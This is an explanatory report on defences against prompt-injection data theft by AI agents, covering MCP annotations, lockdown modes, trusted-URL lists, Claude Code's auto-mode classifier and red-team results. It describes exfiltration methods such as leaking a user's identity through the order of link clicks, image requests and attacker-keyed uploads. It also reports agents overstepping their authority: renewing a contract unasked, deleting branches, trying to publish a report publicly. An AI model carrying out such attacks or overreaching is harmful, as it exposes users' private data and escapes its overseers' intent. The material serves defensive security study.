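OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, comes closest to the trifecta's reasoning. OpenAI warns that combining two of the three conditions, access to sensitive data and the ability to send things outside, "creates a disclosure path", and tells companies to test tools together as well as one at a time. The third condition appears elsewhere in the guide as a general principle that security staff should assume an agent's context is untrusted, which leaves a company that applies it to every agent with only the other two conditions to check.

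Even so, the guide mentions neither Willison nor Meta. It cites STRIDE, OWASP's lists, two MITRE catalogues of attackers' methods and several established security frameworks. In the guide's own method for assessing an agent, the assessor starts with everything the agent can reach and then works out how much harm is still possible once the controls are working. The most important limit is the worst thing the agent can finish before it needs an independent decision.

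One of OpenAI's examples involves no attacker. An invoice-processing agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. The company allows payments to that vendor and of that size, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it would not catch this mistake. OpenAI's staff may well know the trifecta, but the guide reads more like ordinary corporate security extended to agents.

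Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers who use Claude Code or its underlying software, links to Willison's trifecta post under "Further reading", alongside OWASP's list for language models and the manuals for several isolation programs. The guide's advice fits the post. Anthropic writes that if a malicious file contains instructions for an agent to send customer data to an outside server, network controls can block the request entirely. But engineers restricted programs' network access long before anyone built agents, so the link shows that Anthropic wanted its customers to read Willison but doesn't show that it got the advice from him.

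### Four hints about each tool

MCP has had a way of labelling risky tools since the revision of 26 March 2025, almost three months before Willison defined the trifecta. A server's developer can attach "annotations" to each tool, including four yes-or-no hints. The client (the program on the assistant's side) can use these hints to decide how carefully to treat the tool.

| Hint | What "yes" means | Assumed if the developer leaves it out |
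|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems, such as the web | Yes |

A client that follows the specification therefore treats an unlabelled tool as the riskiest kind. In practice, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a 16 March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

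MCP's designers knew from the start that an annotation might be false. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The designers compromised by calling each annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust it unless they trust the server.

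The hints therefore enforce nothing. The owner of a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and program it to delete the user's files, and MCP does not compare the label with the code. A label also does not make the model less likely to obey planted text. How useful a label is depends on the client, which might ask for confirmation before running a tool marked as destructive.

An accurate hint can also make a tool seem safer than it is. A tool that fetches web pages is read-only because it changes nothing, but an attacker can steal data through the addresses it requests. A client that automatically approves all read-only tools, as some may do for servers they trust, will approve this one.

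### Risk belongs to the session

The March 2026 post is the clearest case of a maker citing the trifecta to explain what its product lacks. The MCP maintainers defined Willison's three conditions and described an attack that used hostile text in a Google Calendar event. The victim's agent had access to an MCP server that read the calendar and a program that ran code on the victim's computer. The calendar server was not dangerous by itself, but an agent that can run any code can also send data anywhere.

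The maintainers concluded that the risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. A tool for searching email, for example, can be safe in one session and dangerous in another, depending on which other tools the agent has. The client therefore cannot determine from any label on the email tool whether it is safe in a given session.

The four hints match the trifecta poorly. `openWorldHint` covers two of the trifecta's conditions, since a tool that deals with the outside world may bring in hostile text, send out private data, or both. No hint marks private data. The maintainers quoted a commenter on Willison's newsletter who suggested a separate label for each condition and a rule that software should never allow all three once a session contains untrusted text. Meta had proposed much the same for its Rule of Two.

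According to the maintainers, several of the five proposals then open would help a client recognise when a session meets all three parts of the test. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal on trust and sensitivity after they ran into gaps while using MCP in their own products. Another would add a larger set of annotations for company policy and user interfaces. The remaining three would each add one hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

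The GitHub and OpenAI proposal thus came from practical experience, and the maintainers used the trifecta to explain why it mattered. They also drew up five questions for judging any new annotation, one of which is whether it helps a client reason about combinations of tools. The trifecta influenced how people think about the protocol but did not change the protocol itself. A new interest group, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, took up the proposals. Its charter, also published by Model Context Protocol, lists six proposals and allows the group to make recommendations but not binding decisions.

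Some of the resistance is sensible. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of the larger proposal because he couldn't see what a client would do differently after reading the new annotations. The maintainers also wanted to distinguish hints from guarantees. They wrote that developers should use network controls or a sandbox if users need to be certain that a tool can't leak data.

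When the maintainers wrote their post, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation. The nearest equivalent was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of its users had turned on. This mode would have stopped the GitHub attack of May 2025, which needed the agent to create a pull request. An optional setting can therefore leave most users without its protection even when it is simple and the attack is well known. Many of the 83 per cent who left it off presumably want an agent that can propose changes, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ignored the danger.

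Developers disagree about whether more annotations would help. According to the maintainers, people who build autonomous agents find confirmation requests annoying and rely on sandboxes instead, so they hardly notice annotations. Companies that buy agents want many more annotations.

Two weeks after the maintainers' post, Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, published *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, which suggested a way to make the hints trustworthy. Stacklok keeps a registry of MCP servers and checks that each one was built from the source code it is supposed to contain. McLuckie proposed that reviewers also read the code to check that the annotations are accurate. A company could then safely apply a rule such as "no tools that reach the outside world after the agent has opened private data", and the hints would become close to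 a deterministic control, at least for servers in the registry. Someone would have to repeat the review whenever a server's code changed. Stacklok also has an interest in the idea because it sells software that applies such rules.

### Addresses that Claude may not compose

Anthropic took a more direct approach when it released a web fetch tool for Claude in September 2025. *Web fetch tool* documents a rule to prevent leaks through web addresses. Claude may open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. The software refuses to fetch any new address Claude writes, even if planted text persuaded Claude to write it.

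The rule is part of the tool, so developers don't have to switch it on. It makes the tool somewhat less convenient, because Claude can't guess a page's address or fill in a search form by editing an address. For stricter protection, developers can also restrict Claude to listed sites or limit the number of pages it may fetch, but neither limit applies by default.

Anthropic advises against using the web fetch tool where Claude handles "untrusted input alongside sensitive data", because this creates a risk of exfiltration. The warning is almost a definition of the trifecta, though it doesn't mention Willison or his term. His post plausibly had some influence, since the tool came out less than three months after it and Anthropic later linked to it in its deployment guide. But researchers had been reporting leaks through web addresses since 2023, and Anthropic had fixed one in its iPhone app,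 so it would have had enough reason to include the warning without his post.

Willison (2025) liked the ban on composed addresses but saw a weakness in what counts as a user's message. Many developers paste emails or documents into that message, so an address an attacker wrote in one of them would be allowed. A single fixed address doesn't reveal much, because the attacker has to write it before knowing the secret, but an attacker who can offer many addresses can learn more.

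Ayush Paul used this method in an attack on Claude's chat app that Willison (2026) described in July. Claude was allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul set up a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude that it had to identify its user by following the links to the right profile. Paul's site had supplied every address, so the rule permitted Claude to visit them. But Claude chose which links to follow, and the site's log recorded those choices in order.

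A choice among 26 links can carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits, far less than an address that contains a whole document. But ten choices can spell a ten-letter name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memory of earlier chats. His site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

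Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem itself, and didn't pay him a bounty. It closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reported. This limits the tool more than the original rule did, because people normally read a website by following links. Claude now needs the user or a search engine to supply each address.

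The episode shows why "external communication" is hard to remove completely. Anthropic had blocked the obvious way to put data into a request, but the data leaked through the order of the requests instead. A cap on the number of fetches would limit this kind of leak even if an attacker found another way to offer the choices.

OpenAI's crawler check leaves the user more freedom than Anthropic's rule. If the crawler has not found an address on the public web, the user gets a warning but can still continue, according to gend.co's *AI agent link safety*. In that case, the protection depends on whether the user reads the warning.

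### Salesforce's approved addresses

Salesforce's safeguard also controls addresses, but its history is easier to trace. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported a leak, which it named ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

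When an agent's answer contains an address that isn't on the list, Salesforce replaces the address with a note saying it was removed. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this stops several attacks, because without the address the user's browser can't request an image and the user can't click through to a fake login page.

Enforcement of Salesforce's Trusted URLs list is mandatory, and administrators have to approve outside sites themselves. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that agents could otherwise lose their links to feedback forms, product manuals and images on other companies' sites. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes the same default in a newer product, where customers who connect Google Drive must add Google's address to the list to finish the setup.

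TechNadu notes that approving an address approves it for the customer's whole Salesforce system, not only for its agents, so a hurried administrator could weaken protection elsewhere. Noma's attack had already shown Salesforce that the quality of such a list matters, because it used an expired domain that was still on an earlier one.

The list does not restrict an agent's tool calls. PromptArmor points out that an agent could still send data through one, and that companies need other defences against this, such as human approval. PromptArmor analysed only the Agentforce chat window, not Salesforce's many other AI features.

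Willison (2025) called ForcedLeak a "classic lethal trifecta" bug, and Salesforce's fix does remove a way to communicate externally, but the label is Willison's rather than Salesforce's. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce said it had released patches to stop agents' output from reaching untrusted addresses, and referred to prompt injection and Noma's report. That report is enough to explain the fix, which Salesforce began enforcing six weeks later.

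### Whose text GitHub shows to an agent

GitHub is unusual because it restricts what an agent reads. Its MCP server has a "lockdown mode" that hides issues, comments and similar items in a public repository unless their author has push access (permission to change the repository's code). GitHub explains that a stranger could otherwise hijack an agent by filing an issue that contains instructions for it.

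Invariant's attack on the Pacman repository relied on a stranger's text reaching the model, and lockdown mode would have stopped it at that first step. Blocking the text also protects against harm other than theft, because text that never reaches the model can't make the agent delete files.

Lockdown mode makes an agent useless for work that depends on submissions from people without push access. Many projects get most of their bug reports from such people, and a maintainer may want an agent to sort through those reports. GitHub therefore advises turning lockdown off for agents that label issues, detect spam or compile public reports, provided they have other safety controls. It recommends that developers explicitly turn the mode on or off for public repositories.

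A test in August 2026 found a larger drawback. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a programmer tried to read two issues in someone else's repository. As expected, the server blocked the first, whose author lacked push access. It also blocked the second, whose author probably had push access. The error message suggested that the server had tried to look up the author's permissions and that GitHub had not let an outsider see them.

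The programmer concluded that the mode suits people who work on their own public repositories but not people who read other people's. That rules out checking whether a public library has a known bug, a job that one of the server's developers had described to Willison in 2025.

Lockdown mode has no effect on private repositories. If a company's staff copy customers' emails into a private issue, the agent will read them. It will also read whatever an attacker writes from a maintainer's stolen account. GitHub's explanation mentions prompt injection but not the trifecta or the Rule of Two, although the mode removes one of the three capabilities in each.

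### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also used the name Lockdown Mode for a feature that takes the opposite approach. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as companies, schools and hospitals. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones.

Lockdown Mode lets planted text reach the model but tries to keep the model from sending anything out. For example, when ChatGPT browses the web, it can read only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. No request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker who gets ChatGPT to put a secret into a web address can't retrieve it from their own server logs.

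The loss of function is considerable. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, lists what a user gives up:

- live web pages, so that search results may be old or missing
- most images in answers
- deep research, in which ChatGPT works through many sources to write a report
- agent mode, in which it carries out tasks on websites
- network access for code that a user runs in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window
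- downloading files for analysis, although users can still upload their own

Personal accounts also lose live access to connected services, and the ability to change things in them, wherever that access or ability conflicts with the protections. Users have to turn the mode on in their security settings, and they can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI wrote in February that most people don't need it and that it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

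Willison (2026) thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good" because it doesn't rely on another AI model, which an attacker might also deceive. He also pointed out that if people with serious secrets need it, ChatGPT's normal settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI more or less agreed in February, when it wrote that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. It now labels these features "Elevated Risk", though the label doesn't block anything.

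Some routes remain open even in Lockdown Mode. The mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can have its own internet access. Organisations also decide which apps their staff may use in it. OpenAI advises them to judge each app by who can see the result of an action. It recommends against letting ChatGPT write to an app, even a trusted one, unless the administrator is sure that an attacker can't see what it writes. In the Supabase and Atlassian attacks, for example, the attacker read the stolen data in a reply to a support ticket.

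Even in Lockdown Mode, planted text can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The mode also does not change how ChatGPT's memory works, so an instruction saved to memory during a protected chat could remain there when the user turns the mode off for a later chat.

Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions the trifecta. The help page describes some app actions as possible "sinks" for stolen data and others as "sources" of it. These terms come from source-sink analysis, an older engineering method that OpenAI also used in 2026 to explain ChatGPT's other defences. This suggests that OpenAI's engineers reached the design through their own method, although Willison's term was well known by then. The feature fits the trifecta so well that Willison could explain it in a few sentences, but that fit doesn't show where the idea came from.

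### Why makers cut the outgoing channel

Most of these safeguards limit what can leave.

| Safeguard | What it cuts | On by default | Link to the trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's tool annotations | Nothing without a client that acts on them | Cautious values if left out | Older than the trifecta; the maintainers later cited it |
| Supabase's read-only setup | Writing to the database | Recommended in the documentation | Another origin: preventing accidents |
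| Anthropic's web fetch rule | Addresses that Claude composes | Yes | Same logic, no citation |
| Salesforce's trusted addresses | Unapproved addresses in answers | Yes | Another origin: Noma's report |
| GitHub's lockdown mode | Text from strangers | No | Same logic, no citation |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Live requests and many actions | No | Same logic, in OpenAI's own terms |

Willison has argued since 2025 that the outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove, and that removing it does the least damage to a product. People buy an email assistant because it can read their email, so without access to private data there is little left to sell. Untrusted content is nearly as hard to give up, because useful information often comes from strangers. But an assistant can still work well with an outgoing channel closed, for example if it can't display images from unknown websites.

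Software can also check an address more easily than a text. A program can compare an address with a list and get the same answer every time, whereas nobody has written a program that reliably recognises planted instructions. Anthropic's rule and Salesforce's list both work this way, unlike Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges the agent's actions. GitHub could restrict incoming text because it can check who wrote each issue and whether that person may change the code. An email program has no similar record of which senders deserve trust.

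Bug reports also lead makers to close the routes through which data leaks. A researcher who demonstrates a leak has to show how the data got out, and the maker can close that route within weeks. In 2025, researchers used the address of an image to steal code from the chatbot of the software company GitLab, which then restricted links and images to trusted sites. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that lets companies turn off images and clickable links in agents built with Copilot Studio, and gives exfiltration as the reason.

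Private data can sometimes be removed. In its deployment guide, Anthropic recommends keeping passwords and access keys outside the agent's environment. The agent sends a request without a key, and a separate program adds the key on the way out. Because the agent never sees the key, planted text can't make the agent reveal it. This works because the agent doesn't need to read the key, but it would not work for emails that a user wants summarised, which the agent has to read.

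Cutting off an agent's outgoing channel is hard because data can leave by many routes. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any site on its approved list, and Willison has collected cases in which attackers exploited this. In November 2025 the default list for the browser in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public service that records every request it receives, so an attacker could read the stolen data there. In January 2026 researchers attacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which could connect only to certain sites, including Anthropic's own. Planted text got the agent to upload the victim's files to Anthropic's site with the attacker's access key, which put the files in the attacker's account.

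In May 2026 a similar leak turned up in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Microsoft let the agent send email without approval if the message went to the user's own inbox. Although nobody else could read the message, it could contain an image from an attacker's server, and when the user opened it, the image request sent the attacker links to the user's files.

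## Model-based defences and the claim to have beaten the trifecta, summer and autumn 2026

Closing a route through which data can leave makes a product less useful, and the leaks from Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork show that a maker can easily miss such a route. During 2026 Anthropic increasingly relied on Claude to resist planted text, and on other models to check what Claude reads and does. An agent defended this way can keep its access to private data, untrusted content and the outside world.

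Early results depended heavily on the setting. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker got past its model Opus 4.5 in a browser 1.4 per cent of the time, with improved safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the chance over 200 attempts only to 57.1 per cent.

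Opus 5 followed in July. In its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic describes a test in which an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks on a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded at least once on seven tasks against Opus 4.8 and on one against Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The press went further, with headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had said in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

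### A second model in place of the user

Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file, unless they had switched the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-layer mode between those extremes.

The first defence is a probe that scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning before Claude reads the text. The second is a separate classifier model that reviews Claude's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the tools' output or Claude's explanations.

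Suppose a file contains planted instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and Claude follows them. The classifier never reads the file, so the planted text can't influence it. It sees only that Claude is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and blocks the action. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

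The engineers considered four dangers, including prompt injection, but they tuned the classifier to honest mistakes and "overeager" behaviour, in which Claude does more than the user wanted. For example, Claude had once deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

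Auto mode began as a research preview, and Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the mode might still allow some risky actions. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, later versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use the company's settings for US health-privacy law.

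### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the change largely by showing how badly people reviewed permission requests. The company hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor for a paid coding study. The developers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 developers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

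Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The developers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful. The commands were obviously dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to disguise one, which would probably make it harder for both people and the classifier to catch.

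Records of real use also suggest that people pay little attention to permission requests. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests, although most are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off, so for many users auto mode would not be replacing human review. Anthropic's engineers had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

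Anthropic's study matters for any rule that falls back on a person, as Meta's Rule of Two does when an agent has all three dangerous properties. People in the study let through about six of every seven dangerous commands, so supervision adds very little protection if it means approving commands all day. Meta's rule also allows another reliable check in place of a person. Auto mode did far better than the human reviewers, but it still let through one dangerous command in nine, which makes it hard to call reliable.

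Approval may work better when users are asked about a whole plan, or are asked rarely. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Someone who confirms one hotel booking a week may also consider it more carefully than someone approving a fiftieth command of the day. The study didn't test either case, but its results favour designs that ask rarely and only about decisions with real consequences.

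### What zero in 720 can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and each contained a planted instruction to do something irreversible, such as sending out private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Auto-review, the comparable mode in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

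Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". His colleague Cat Wu had said at a conference a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

Zero successes in 720 attempts could occur even if the true success rate were above zero. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^720. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.4 per cent, so a true rate much above that would be hard to reconcile with the result.

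But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent tests, because a planted text that fails once will probably fail again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent.

The truth is probably somewhere between, and Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 shows how strongly successes can cluster. An attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, 0.18 per cent of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 14. Scattered at random, those successes would have fallen in about 12 scenarios, but they fell in only four. The 0.18 per cent rate alone doesn't show that one scenario in ten had a weakness.

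The Trajectory Labs test also provides little evidence about auto mode, because almost all the resistance came from the models. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The system card has better evidence for the extra layers.

| Test | Model | No extra safeguards | With safeguards |
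|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Latest Claude models | 0.09% of attempts | None (auto mode) |
| Trajectory Labs, same scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.56%, in 13 scenarios | 0.18%, in 4 scenarios (probes only) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70%, in 11 scenarios | None (auto mode) |
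| Browser, same scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, in 71 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

*Results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are for the models with extended thinking.*

In the browser test, attackers beat Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 per cent of artificial attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. At a 7 per cent miss rate, about 27 of the 1,290 browser attempts on Mythos 5 would have got through if the classifier had been the only defence. None did, so either the probes helped or these attacks were easier for the classifier to recognise.

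All these limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs tested the newer models with attacks optimised against an older one, Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to these models but had not been adapted to them. Anthropic warns in the system card, citing Nasr and colleagues, that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Anthropic adds that real attackers seldom get to practise freely, but anyone can buy Claude Code and practise on it.

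### Six thousand emails

Members of the public had already tried something similar. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and inviting strangers to get the secrets out. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with Opus 4.6 as its model and fifteen lines of safety instructions. It had private data, read mail from anyone and could reply, so it had all three parts of the trifecta.

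Within three days, about 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails, including fake support tickets and messages from people posing as administrators. The total later reached 6,000, according to Willison (2026), and nobody got the secret. By then Irarrázaval had spent $500 on the model, and Google had suspended his account because of the volume of mail.

The six thousand failures were even less independent than the 720, so the larger number is not necessarily stronger evidence. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip messages that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred real ones has no such warning. Fiu's instructions also named the file it had to protect, whereas an ordinary mailbox contains secrets that nobody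 has listed.

Most people tried once or sent variations in quick succession. Irarrázaval thought someone who built up trust over twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. On Hacker News, one commenter called $100 a very good price for so many examples of attacks, and a prize that small was unlikely to attract anyone with a valuable new method. Another asked what Fiu was supposed to do with its mail, and thought it would be easy to trick into installing a harmful program if it carried out ordinary requests.

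Willison took the result as a sign that training had made attacks much harder, which matched his own experience. He still advised against any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

### Attacks with nothing to detect

Willison replied to Anthropic's August post in the same spirit. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped prompt injection. He also pointed to a case he thought no version of auto mode could handle. A software package might include instructions to fetch some files before running its tests, as many honest packages do, and the program that fetches them could steal the user's data. The classifier's input would look like a developer's agent following normal setup instructions.

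Willison had predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster for coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and wrote that he would love to be wrong. In the meantime, he intended to work harder at running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Nineteen days later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in up to 80 per cent of runs. The sample was small. In a few runs Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up.

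People then argued about whether this was prompt injection. A reader of the programmers' forum Lobste.rs pointed out that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the attacker's website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings cause the harm. In the Hacker News discussion *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, one commenter compared it to an ordinary trojan (a harmful program disguised as something useful) tailored to Claude's habits. Another thought it would work just as well with manual approval, or on a person working without AI. Someone else answered that auto mode matters because it gives people a false sense of security, so they don't bother with a sandbox.

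Rehberger's attack is more accurately described as something other than prompt injection, and the new label helps to explain why. Crosley observes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a classifier looking for planted instructions finds nothing here, because there are none. Training Claude to ignore such instructions would not help either. If the attack did count as prompt injection, Anthropic's claim to have nearly eliminated it in Claude Code would be wrong. Under the more accurate description, the claim may survive, but it covers less than a user would assume.

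AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that planted instructions scattered through a software library's code could take over Claude Code in auto mode, and Codex in Auto-review, when a user asked either agent to check the library for security problems. The affected models included Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

A third kind of attack puts the malicious request in the task itself. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July study in which Singh, Yang and Chen wrote malicious issues for coding agents to resolve. Across Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5 per cent of the issues got past every safeguard. That figure combines three products, so it doesn't measure auto mode, but it shows why low rates on one benchmark don't carry over to another. When a user tells an agent to do what an issue asks, a malicious issue looks like the user's own request.

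Results for one model also do not carry over to the next. Anthropic tested prompt injection again on a later model, Mythos 5.1, according to that model's system card. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers had beaten Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios but Sonnet 5 in only nine, although both belonged to the same generation.

### Whether the trifecta is still a sound test

The trifecta is a set of three conditions, but Shihipar jokes as if it were an attack that a good enough model can defeat. A model that resists almost every planted text leaves all three conditions in place, so it makes theft less likely but doesn't rule it out, as removing one of the conditions would.

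How much the difference matters depends on scale and on what the agent can reach. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark from 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. According to the system card, a single attempt had a 0.2 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 without extra safeguards. If 10,000 such agents read a page containing an attack that effective, it would succeed about 20 times on average. In practice the number would probably be close to zero or much higher than 20, since the agents would all be running the same model. A developer might accept that risk for an agent that sees a shopping list, but not for one that has access to a company's servers.

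Most agents do not run on Opus 5. On the same benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. People who use an agent often don't know which model it runs on. Products also differ in their safeguards. In July Willison described hidden instructions that Copilot for Word could copy from one document into the next. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on the problem but did not yet have a fix that covered the whole class of attack.

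The trifecta also remained more useful than the term "prompt injection" when Rehberger's attack blurred that term's definition, because developers can ask what a hijacked agent could read and where it could send that data without deciding what to call the attack. Rehberger advised running agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, which removes most of the private data and the means of sending it out.

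Auto mode does cover leaks that happen without an attacker, which the trifecta leaves out. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude once tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Keeping strangers' text away from Claude would not have prevented the attempt.

Developers can combine the two approaches. Anthropic writes in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and that users who need a hard guarantee against an action should add a rule that denies it. Such rules apply in every mode. Auto mode also works alongside Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer can let the classifier handle routine approvals and still limit what a command can reach if the classifier is wrong.

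## What developers did with the warnings, to December 2026

Safeguards such as auto mode and sandboxes help only the people who use them. In January 2026, large numbers of developers began using OpenClaw, a personal assistant that came with few safeguards and was most useful when it had all three capabilities of the trifecta.

### A popular assistant with all three capabilities

Fiu, the agent that received 6,000 hostile emails, ran on OpenClaw, a program the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. A user sends OpenClaw requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and it carries them out using the files, programs and accounts the user has given it access to. Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* on 30 January that OpenClaw, then two months old, had over 114,000 stars on GitHub. Programmers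 use stars to bookmark or applaud a project, so a star doesn't show that anyone installed it. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by mid-February (Willison, 2026). *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it became the most-starred software project on GitHub on 3 March, with 250,829, and passed 360,000 by late April.

Some users bought a separate computer, often a Mac Mini, so that OpenClaw couldn't destroy their main one. They then connected OpenClaw to their private email, which left the lethal trifecta "very much in play", as Willison put it. A second computer protects the files on the first, but an email account is just as exposed from either machine. These users' threat model covered accidents and damage but not theft.

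OpenClaw users also had a good reason to connect their email. One user had it buy a car by negotiating with several dealers, which required reading strangers' messages, knowing the buyer's private details and writing back. Willison admitted that it was hard to ignore the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind", though he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw himself.

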